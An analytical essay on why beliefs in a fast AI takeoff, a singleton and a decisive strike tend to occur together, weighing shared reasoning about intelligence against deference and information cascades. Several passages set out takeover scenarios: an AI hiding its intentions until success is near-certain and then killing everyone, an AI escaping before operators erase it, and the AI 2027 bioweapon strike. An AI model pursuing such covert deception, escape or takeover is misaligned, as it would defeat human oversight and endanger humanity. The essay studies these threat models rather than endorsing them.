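# Why Beliefs About a Sudden AI Takeover Come Together: Shared Reasoning or Shared Social Origin

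## The three beliefs and the two explanations

One recurring prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is a sudden takeover, in which an AI improves its own abilities within days or months, becomes the only great power in the world, and then defeats humanity in a single move. The prediction combines three beliefs that a person could hold separately, but people who hold one often hold the others. The best-known early writers on these beliefs are Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was then at Oxford.

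There are two competing explanations for why the beliefs go together. On the *shared-reasoning explanation*, all three follow from one view of what intelligence is, so anyone who accepts that view has a reason to accept each belief. On the *social-origin explanation*, people took the beliefs as a set from the same few writers, or from a community where most people already held them. A reader who hears fifty people predict a sudden AI takeover needs to know which explanation is right to judge whether the predictions amount to fifty pieces of evidence or something closer to one.

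### Foom, the singleton and the decisive strike

*Foom* is the informal name for a fast takeoff or intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in an AI's abilities, over days to months, that the AI drives by improving itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good in 1966. The word became familiar through a blog debate in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether foom could happen inside one project (*What Core Argument?* and the posts around it, 2008). Yudkowsky described an AI that at some point becomes able to make large, sustained improvements to itself. Each improvement then helps it make more, until it comes close to the limits of its hardware.

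Two people who both say they expect foom may expect quite different speeds. Yudkowsky's case allowed for a takeoff lasting anywhere from a week to two years. He thought the difference mattered less on a computer's timescale than on a human's, since a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10^15 consecutive operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. In Bostrom's scheme, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews, a fast takeoff from human-level to superintelligent AI takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries.

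A *singleton* is a single decision-making agency at the top level of the world, with no rival able to oppose it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that it could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly for a reason unrelated to AI. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and he saw this trend as pointing towards one authority at the top.

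The third belief needs a preliminary term. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. A *decisive strike* is one sudden move by which an AI with such an advantage disables or kills its human opponents. Having the advantage and using it are different things. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, hosted an online discussion of Bostrom's term in which one participant suggested the United States of 1945 as a case. With the only atomic bombs in existence it might have been able to dominate the world, and it did not try. (Another participant doubted that it could have: the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion.)

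All three beliefs appear in a scenario close to the one Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky when summing up the debate. A company builds an AI so weak that nobody outside notices it. The AI learns to rewrite its own code, and within a few weeks this self-improvement, or foom, makes it far better than any human team at science and engineering. It is then a singleton, because no other project is near it and no government can stop it or catch up. In a decisive strike, it orders some proteins by mail under a plausible cover story, uses them to build a small and very powerful manufacturing base, and disables its opponents before they know there is a conflict. Yudkowsky suggested the proteins, and Hanson replied that they showed how extreme an intelligence Yudkowsky was assuming.

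It is easy to accept one part of this story without the others. Hanson pointed out that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it, so foom need not end in a singleton. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. Other people expect a decisive advantage but no attack by an AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose proponents believe that the first actor to develop superintelligence will gain military and economic dominance over everyone else. In their view, that actor can be a state or a company.

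Loose wording can hide the gaps between these beliefs. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses "Foom" to mean a rapid intelligence explosion that then dismantles humanity. Anyone who uses the word this way joins two of the beliefs by definition, before giving a reason for either.

### Beliefs that go together and people who agree

"These beliefs go together" can mean that a person who holds one of them tends to hold the others, which is a correlation within persons. It can also mean that many people give much the same answers, which is agreement between persons. Either can occur without the other. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities, in percent, that five people might assign to foom, a singleton and a decisive strike. The left side shows correlation without agreement, and the right side shows the reverse.

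| Person | Linked: foom | Linked: singleton | Linked: strike | Similar: foom | Similar: singleton | Similar: strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 10 | 5 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| Boris | 30 | 25 | 30 | 79 | 79 | 82 |
| Carol | 50 | 50 | 45 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| David | 70 | 75 | 75 | 81 | 79 | 78 |
| Emma | 95 | 90 | 95 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

With the linked answers, the correlation between each pair of beliefs is about 0.99, so anyone who knows what Emma thinks about foom can guess what she thinks about a strike. Emma and Anna still disagree about all three beliefs. With the similar answers, all five people firmly hold all three beliefs, and everyone is within two points of 80. But the correlation between each pair is exactly zero. A person slightly above average on foom is no more likely to be above average on the singleton, so there is no link between the beliefs to explain.

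Measuring the within-person link therefore requires a sample that includes doubters as well as believers, and some doubters do reject the beliefs as a set. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the chains of premises behind opinions that guests expressed on a long-running podcast. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued both that AI will develop gradually and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. *Why They Disagree* makes no claim about why speakers argue as they do, so LeCun's case is an example of the link but doesn't explain it.

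Shared reasoning explains why the three beliefs are linked within a person, but not why so many people came to the same view of intelligence in the first place. A social origin could explain both, since people who accept or reject the beliefs as a package will have linked beliefs, and people who got the package from the same source will agree. But agreement alone is weak evidence of a social origin, because people also agree when they have observed the same facts.

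### Logical, psychological and social links

Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone argued about foom. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) called the link between a person's beliefs *constraint* and measured it by how well you can predict someone's other attitudes once you know one of them. For instance, an American who opposed expanding Social Security probably opposed steeply progressive income taxes too. Converse traced constraint to three kinds of source.

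Some of the connections between people's beliefs are logical. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better balance in the budget. But logic constrains only people who consider the ideas together, and Converse noted that Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Few strictly logical connections exist among the three beliefs about AI. A decisive strike requires a decisive strategic advantage by definition, so a person who gives the strike 60% and the advantage 30% has made a mistake. But foom does not by definition imply a singleton, nor does a singleton imply a strike.

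Psychological sources are looser. Converse wrote of "crowning postures", general premises that bind together many specific opinions, as the survival of the fittest did for social Darwinists. People who know such a system well feel that its parts follow from one another, but outsiders can be badly wrong about what follows. The Shakers prized labour-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish, another plain-dressing and withdrawn sect, would have expected them to shun machines.

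Beliefs can come together for social reasons in two ways. First, people in the same position share interests and information, which can lead them all to the same combination of opinions, and they may work out a more abstract rationale for it afterwards. Second, very few people ever create a wide-ranging system of belief. Everyone else receives these systems in what Converse called "packages" and comes to see them as natural wholes. People learn which beliefs go together much more easily than they learn why. Converse expected that a large majority of Americans had absorbed the idea that Communists are atheists, but that no more than about a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

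According to the shared-reasoning explanation, people hold the three beliefs together mainly because one general view of intelligence supports all three, and to a lesser extent because the beliefs logically imply one another. According to the social-origin explanation, they do so mainly because they learned the beliefs from other people as a set. Social position may also play some part. When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. However, the sample is small, most of the 182 people invited did not take part, and the company researchers may have known more or have joined because they already expected explosive growth.

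Converse thought that constraint was more social than psychological, and more psychological than logical. That ranking may not hold for beliefs about AI, because his main evidence came from the general public, and he expected people who think about a subject often to be far more consistent. People who write about AI takeover are closer to the elites he described than to the general public.

### Two causal pictures and a mixture

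If the shared-reasoning explanation is right, a person's view of intelligence leads separately to each of the three beliefs. If that view changes, all three beliefs should change, whoever the person's friends are. Someone who reached the same view alone should come to the same beliefs.

If the social-origin explanation is right, people get all three beliefs from the same source, such as a book, a blog or a circle of colleagues. A person could then lose confidence in the argument for foom but keep believing in foom for as long as the circle did. Someone who shares the view of intelligence but has never encountered the source would have no particular tendency to combine the three beliefs.

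Both explanations could also be partly right. A community could pass on a view of intelligence through a real argument that its members understand and find convincing, and that view could then lead them to each of the three beliefs. Reasoning would explain why each member holds the three beliefs together, while the community would explain why its members think alike.

The three beliefs might become more closely linked without anyone teaching people how they connect. Converse reports an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms across a long questionnaire and gave it to students without telling them that the questions were connected. When they answered it again a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent. A community that keeps raising three questions together could have a similar effect, even if it supplied none of the answers.

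It can be hard to tell which explanation fits a person's beliefs, even for that person. One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, recalls working through Yudkowsky's long series of essays in 2014 and 2015. The model of unfriendly AI seemed to make sense, but the commenter recalls mostly trusting Yudkowsky because he was so much smarter on such things.

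### Deference and independence

*Deference* means moving one's opinion towards another person's because that person holds it. A patient defers to a doctor by taking a medicine the doctor recommends without checking the doctor's reasoning.

An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from their own examination of a question, setting aside what others believe. A diner who finds the soup too salty while the rest of the table praises it has the independent impression that it is too salty, even if she decides in the end that her palate must be off today. The post *Independent impressions* adds a rule that is easy to miss: other people's reasons may count towards an independent impression, and only the bare fact that they believe something may not. (Yudkowsky, according to the EA Forum entry on the term, suggested the name.)

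Two opinions are *conditionally independent* if, once you know the truth, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose two neighbours each have their own thermometer. If you know the real temperature, one neighbour's reading doesn't help you guess the other's. But if they share a thermometer that reads two degrees high, one neighbour's reading lets you predict the other's. In symbols, with T for the truth and A and B for the two opinions, conditional independence means that P(A | T, B) = P(A | T).

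Independent impressions are not always conditionally independent. Two people may read the same book carefully and, without deferring to anyone, find its argument sound. But if the argument contains a subtle mistake, both are likely to miss it, and their agreement is then worth much less than two separate investigations. The mixed picture is vulnerable to this problem. Plain deference can make it worse through an information cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier opinions and add no evidence of their own.

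Suppose a person is twice as likely to believe in a sudden takeover if it is really coming as if it is not, and a listener starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 in its favour. One believer moves the odds to 2 to 1,000. Each further believer doubles them again, provided the opinions are conditionally independent, so ten believers bring the odds to about even and fifty bring them to about a trillion to one. If forty-nine of the fifty copied the remaining one, the odds are still 2 to 1,000. The post on deferring about timelines raises the worry that everything its community knows on that subject comes from the same ten or so people. Ten good sources would be worth having, but hearing their views from fifty people would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is. If forecasters' opinions are partly correlated, the strength of their combined evidence falls between these extremes and can be calculated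 with a formula.

Surveys give only a partial view of the clustering. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of correlated beliefs among 111 AI experts, who tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. However, none of the questionnaire's nine statements concerned foom, a singleton or a decisive strike. In an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median estimated chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was 15% in the AGI (artificial general intelligence) group and 5% in the TOP100 group. This is a difference in belief about speed alone. No published survey has measured, in the same people, all three beliefs and exposure to the founding texts, the few early, widely read works that present the beliefs together. Such a survey could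 show whether the beliefs are still linked among people who have never read those works.

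## The case that one view of intelligence supports all three beliefs

The shared-reasoning explanation rests on the view that intelligence is one general ability, that machines could have far more of it than any human, and that whoever has enough of it can use it to produce more. Checking how far this view supports each of the three beliefs doesn't require a survey.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the best-known early version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed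 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In that passage he argued for foom, but not for a singleton or a strike.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By optimization he meant steering the future towards outcomes ranked high in some order of preference, as the chess computer Deep Blue steered games towards positions where it had won. But Deep Blue worked in only one domain, chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains, but much more slowly than engineers do, which is why the definition includes the word "efficient".

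Later books kept the core of this view of intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote about intellects that far outperform humans in virtually every domain of interest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it.

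People who hold this view also think humans are far from the top of the scale. Yudkowsky pointed out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that they write computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, while a processor performs billions of operations per second. He saw no reason why building better minds should suddenly become much harder just above the human level.

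### Reinvested intelligence and foom

An AI that is better at computer science than its makers can apply that skill to its own design. Whether foom follows depends on how much each improvement helps the AI find the next one and how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky illustrated both conditions with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for him to shut it down. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

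Yudkowsky described three possibilities for an AI. If *k* is well below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find and progress fizzles out. This could happen if each small gain in performance takes many times more computing power than the last. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, but no single system outruns the rest. If *k* is far above 1 and each round is short, the result is foom.

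His main evidence for the last possibility was human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to improve. Natural selection is also a crude process that never used the brains it produced to plan the next ones, whereas an AI could use its own intelligence to plan its successors.

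This evidence is suggestive but limited. It comes from a single lineage, and what was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. Yudkowsky accepted that engineers might take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the human level, but he said this would astonish him because nothing anyone had observed suggested such an odd pattern of difficulty.

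Bostrom put the question into a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. Bostrom called the point when the AI starts to supply most of it the *crossover*. From then on, making the AI more intelligent also increases the optimization power.

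How fast such an AI improves still depends on recalcitrance. The table assumes that the AI supplies all the effort, that this effort grows in proportion to its ability, and that its ability takes a year to double the first time. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times as able.

| Each time ability doubles, recalcitrance... | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
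|---|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | just under 2 years |
| stays the same | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| doubles | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

All three rows describe a general intelligence that improves itself. A person could therefore accept the whole view and still expect that improvement to take a thousand years. To expect foom, they also have to believe that recalcitrance stays low.

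A hardware bottleneck could keep it high. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to make large gains with computers it already has or can quickly rent, because building a chip factory takes years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software could sustain the feedback loop with a fixed amount of hardware. If it could, a shortage of chips would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

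Experiments are another possible bottleneck. AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a system with it, and training takes time however clever the researcher is. If waiting for experiments takes up half of each research cycle, even an AI that thinks infinitely fast can only double the pace. People who expect foom reply that a better researcher needs fewer experiments, because it can learn more from each one and discard bad ideas without testing them. The general view of intelligence doesn't settle how far thought can replace observation, which is an empirical question.

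### From foom to a singleton

Fast improvement matters for the singleton because it turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. If two projects are on the same path six months apart and ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as able as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the lead is six doublings and the leader is 64 times as able. In general, the ratio is 2^(L/D), where L is the lead and D is the doubling time.

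This ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. It grows if the doublings get shorter, as they do in the first row of the table above. On that path, the ratio is 1 + L/T, where T is the time left until the leader's curve becomes vertical. (Physical limits would stop any real AI before that point.) A project with a six-month lead is 1.5 times as able as its rival with a year to go, 7 times as able with a month to go, and about 61 times as able with three days to go.

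Yudkowsky thought that even a week's lead might be enough for one AI to hold back its competitors. In his example, the nearest competitor is seven days behind when the leading AI's ability rises sharply, and by the time the competitor reaches the same point, the leader can shut it down or restrict its growth. He wrote that sufficiently high returns would produce a singleton almost regardless of anything else. If some trick took an AI to superintelligence within five seconds, a second project would be very unlikely to find the trick in that time.

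With less extreme returns, the result depends on whether the leader's methods leak. If a rival that started six months behind can copy each improvement half a month after the leader makes it, the original delay no longer matters. If ability doubles every month, the leader is then only 1.4 times as able as the rival. The leader would have the same advantage if ability doubled every year, nothing leaked, and the rival stayed six months behind.

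Yudkowsky used two comparisons to show how much this matters. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because useful human genes didn't spread to them. AI projects would be more like China and Australia if they published their research, traded improvements and built similar systems. They would be more like humans and chimpanzees if they kept their methods secret, or if their systems differed so much that an improvement to one was useless to another.

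Yudkowsky leaned towards the winner-take-all outcome, mainly because he expected very high returns. He also thought that AI systems of the time were too diverse to share improvements easily, but he partly conceded this point to Hanson, who had argued that AI designs would become more alike. Yudkowsky wrote that this argument and the fast progress of open-source chess programs had made him take the other outcome more seriously.

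Another condition comes from *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, which points out that self-improvement leads to a singleton only if it is the fastest way to improve an AI. Suppose an AI working alone can double its ability in a month, but a thousand companies that trade ideas can double theirs in two weeks. The AI working alone fooms by any ordinary standard but still falls behind the companies.

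Bostrom drew a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. In past technological races, that gap was often a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If a takeoff lasts a few days, one project will probably finish its takeoff before the next project starts its own, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

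A singleton doesn't have to come from a lead. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, American and Chinese AIs of comparable power agree to build a common successor, which then controls the world. Belief in a singleton therefore depends less on foom than the derivation might suggest.

### From a singleton to a strike

An AI that is 64 times as able as a rival at designing software still needs to convert that ability into physical power to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

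In 2013, Yudkowsky again imagined the AI building molecular factories from mail-order proteins, which it could design once it had worked out how proteins fold. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system without general intelligence, became able to predict the structures of most proteins with high accuracy, but nobody has used it to build a molecular factory. This shows that solving a scientific problem Yudkowsky had treated as a threshold can leave most of the engineering still to do. It doesn't refute him, because he expected a general superintelligence to use the proteins and allowed that it might find a cleverer route.

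The AI must also have a goal that conflicts with human survival. Yudkowsky relied on two further theses for this. The *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent of almost any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different goals will mostly seek the same resources, such as matter and energy. An AI could therefore harm people even if harming them was not its goal. Neither thesis makes harm inevitable, and Yudkowsky stressed that foom could be good or bad depending on the AI's goals.

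Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned whether AIs will pursue their goals the way this argument requires. An agent that always does whatever best serves its goal has a reason to seize every resource it can. But a system can reliably make a supermarket chain more profitable, for instance, without looking for radically new ways to do so. Grace called such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and thought customers might prefer them because extreme goal-seekers are hard to use safely.

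Even a hostile AI with a decisive advantage could take over gradually. In Grace's outline of the standard argument, superhuman AI might either destroy humanity rapidly or accumulate power and resources until humans no longer control the future. Predicting a decisive strike requires a reason for the AI to prefer a single sudden move.

In a written discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill everyone. People who had built one superintelligence could build another that might seriously threaten the first, and killing them all would easily prevent that. An AI trying to minimise its chance of losing would hide its intentions while it raised its probability of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. It would act only when waiting longer would hurt its chances more than help them. Humans would see nothing happen until everybody died within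 a few seconds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a similar sequence, in which the AI prepares covertly before it acts openly.

This reasoning is quite strong when the AI has overwhelming power, a goal that conflicts with human survival and plenty of time. With less power or less time, an early and clumsy attempt becomes more likely. Yudkowsky, too, thought that a young AI might try to escape before it was ready if it expected its operators to erase it.

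### Why uncertain steps can still produce linked beliefs

The view of intelligence does not logically imply the three beliefs. A person who accepts it can still reject one or more of them if they expect experiments to be slow, secrets to leak, a long delay between designs and working machines, or AIs not to seek power.

The beliefs can still be closely linked. Suppose a supporter of the view gives foom a probability of 80%, a singleton 80% if there is foom, and a strike 80% if there is a singleton. Ignoring other routes, the supporter's overall probabilities are 80% for foom, 64% for a singleton and 51% for a strike. A doubter who gives each step 10% ends up with 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Neither person thinks any step is certain, but the supporter is far more confident of all three beliefs.

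The supporter's confidence in every step comes from one view of intelligence. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to steer around obstacles will expect a superintelligence to steer around the obstacles at each step. Yudkowsky remarked that a pile of uranium won't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod. An intelligent agent might try to remove whatever is holding it back. If chips are scarce, it can write better code or steal computing time, and if laboratories are slow, it can look for a quicker process. This view therefore raises a person's confidence in foom, in the lead and in the AI's physical power.

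It can also make the argument too easy to win. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would seek out useful possibilities that humans don't know about, so our ignorance should generally raise our estimate of what it could do. But he acknowledged that if unknown possibilities can answer any objection, the argument would survive in every possible world and so gives us no information about ours. He wrote that he was not sure what procedure could settle such disputes. Instead of relying on this point, he based his case for foom on evolution and the shortcomings of human brains, which people can at least examine.

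### One ability or a mass of content

Hanson has long said that he disagrees with this argument's starting point. Much of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about foom was over whether intelligence is one thing that depends on a few large insights or a mass of content that people and machines accumulate piece by piece. A small project could suddenly pull ahead of everybody if a few insights account for most of intelligence and it finds the last one. If intelligence is mostly content, each project can produce only a small fraction of it and will do better by trading with the others.

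They disagreed about EURISKO, for example, a program from around 1980 that could modify its own rules for solving problems. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, found that it eventually ran out of useful improvements. He concluded that it had too little knowledge, and spent the following decades building CYC, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson agreed with Lenat that AI researchers overrated architecture, the general design of a system, and underrated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had stalled because it wasn't intelligent enough to keep improving itself, as expected of a system with *k* below 1.

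They also interpret human history differently. Humans have vastly more power than chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky attributed this mainly to better brains. The rival account, which he discussed at length in 2013, holds that the decisive change was humans becoming able to pass on what they learned, so that each generation started with more knowledge. On this view, that change could happen only once. An AI trained on human writing would already have its benefits, and there might be no second jump of the same size beyond the human level.

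In a later post, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson imagined people who noticed that many things can be better or worse, inferred that there must be a general quality called "betterness", and feared a machine that would use its betterness to become better still. He thought "intelligence" might be a similar summary word, an average over many separate mental abilities with no single mechanism behind it. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book, he accepted that machines would eventually outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. But he rejected a *local* explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes from weak to dominant within weeks.

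His diagnosis fits the derivation well. If intelligence is mostly content, then recalcitrance is high because there is always more to learn, methods and knowledge spread because trading them is profitable, and nobody gets far enough ahead to strike. Hanson doesn't need a separate objection to each belief, because changing one general assumption weakens all three, as we would expect if the beliefs share their reasoning.

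Events since 2008 have not clearly vindicated either man. Lenat's approach of entering facts by hand did not produce advanced AI, and general learning methods turned out to be far more effective. But these methods need enormous amounts of text, which is accumulated human content, and they advanced through large investments across an industry rather than one secret insight. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI based on deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his arguments. It could equally suggest that an AI can become very general without first improving itself, which leaves less for foom to explain.

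The 2021 discussions returned to the nature of intelligence. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that Yudkowsky's abstract ideas about intelligence could support such confident predictions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI-safety research, read their conversations and suggested that the disagreement came mainly from different views of the shape of the space of possible minds. As he understood Yudkowsky, this space contains a "pit of generality", and any AI that gets close enough to the edge will fall in, meaning that it will keep improving until it is catastrophically powerful.

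Yudkowsky largely accepted the description but divided it into two claims. He was very confident that an AI well above the level of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself to superintelligence if nothing in its design held it back. He was much less sure about what happens below that level, where an AI might improve rapidly just because its makers give it more computing power. Tallinn added that the edge couldn't be arbitrarily sharp, because human evolution had stopped right beside it. If Tallinn is right, there may be a range of abilities in which AIs are about as general as people but don't immediately improve themselves to superintelligence.

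### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

A recent dispute shows that much still depends on the same question. On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that staged debates are a poor way to find the truth, and called most scenarios of AI doom preposterous.

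Pinker's leading argument was that people who predict doom wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and on to an all-knowing AI. In his view, every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, is limited by what it knows, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

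In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He said progress will level off eventually, but he saw no good reason to think it will stop just below the human level. He said his argument required nothing more complicated.

He then defended the idea of general intelligence with evidence from humans, other animals and AI models. People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a *general factor*, or *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander also compared successive generations of AI models and found that those best at translation were also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training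 in these skills.

The evidence counts against the idea that intelligence is a collection of unrelated tricks, but it supports only part of the full view. The AI comparison is the weakest part of the evidence. Companies give each new generation more data, computing power and training of every kind, so nearly all its scores rise together. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary both increase between ages five and fifteen, though they have no common mechanism. A fairer test would compare models of similar size and date. Even a perfect general factor would only show how abilities vary together, not how high they can go or whether an AI that has more of them can quickly produce still more.

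Alexander's argument from past predictions was stronger. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* recounts a 2022 email discussion in which he and Pinker disagreed about GPT-3. Pinker and several others were more impressed by its blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two, while Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This record is good evidence that general ability scales with size, but much weaker evidence about Pinker's other point, that knowledge of the world requires experiments, because mathematics doesn't require them.

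Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. He opened with a passage from *AI 2027* that describes a decisive strike by a singleton. In it, an AI spends about three months building factories and solar panels around the remaining humans, then kills nearly all of them within hours with biological weapons it has already spread. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

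Other writers also traced the disagreement to the concept of intelligence. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observed that Alexander and Pinker both consider AI dangerous, want to regulate it and oppose a ban, and concluded that they disagree only about the nature of the machine. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, complained that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. A person can also attack the argument without rejecting that assumption. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, published an earlier exchange with Pinker that grew out of an article about diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns diminish quickly enough, a superintelligence might gain little from its additional intelligence even if intelligence is a single quantity.

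The dispute between Pinker and Alexander fits both explanations. Pinker rejects both the view of intelligence and the doom scenarios, while Alexander defends the view and takes the scenarios seriously, as the shared-reasoning explanation predicts. The social-origin explanation predicts the same pattern, because Alexander, unlike Pinker, has spent many years in the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Either of them might also have settled on a conclusion first and then chosen a theory of intelligence to match.

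### What the explanation predicts

If shared reasoning explains why the three beliefs come together, people who reject the view of intelligence should doubt all three, even if they are close to people who hold them. Hanson rejects the view and doubts all three. He shared a blog with Yudkowsky for several years and discussed these arguments with him at length, but he continued to think that a sudden takeover by one AI was unlikely. One person can't establish a pattern, but his case is useful evidence because he had more contact with the leading advocate of the beliefs than most believers do.

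Someone who gives up this view of intelligence should lower their probabilities for all three beliefs, and usually lower the one for foom the most. They have lost the main reason for expecting foom, but could still expect a singleton because human societies have been growing larger for thousands of years.

The derivation also predicts how people will disagree if they accept the view but doubt one of the extra premises. Someone who thinks AI companies can't keep secrets should still expect foom but be less confident of a singleton. Someone who thinks factories and laboratories will always be slow should accept rapid progress in software but doubt the sudden strike. People who took the beliefs as a package would have no particular reason to split them at these points. A survey could test this by asking about leaks, experiments, manufacturing and the three beliefs, then checking whether people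 with each doubt are less confident in the belief that depends on it.

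## How deference and information cascades could spread the beliefs

A person can come to expect a sudden AI takeover without examining the argument for it. If thoughtful people who have studied the question expect one, their view is some evidence, and a busy person may reasonably rely on it. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, called this *epistemic deferring* and distinguished it from deferring to authority, where people go along with a view because of a formal or social expectation. Both could be part of the social-origin explanation, but epistemic deferring can mislead a whole community even if every member is honest, sensible and free to disagree.

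### Private signals and visible choices

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how an information cascade can happen. In their model, people choose one after another between two options that are equally likely at the outset to be right. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees and that points to the right option more often than the wrong one. They also see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

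Suppose the question is whether a sudden takeover is coming, and each signal is right two times in three. Nora chooses first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Omar goes second and can work out Nora's signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and we assume he breaks the tie by following his own.

Petra, who goes third, can therefore work out both earlier signals. If Nora and Omar chose differently, their signals cancel and Petra is in the position Nora was in. But if both said yes, Petra knows of two signals for yes, which hers can't outweigh, so she says yes even if her own signal is for no.

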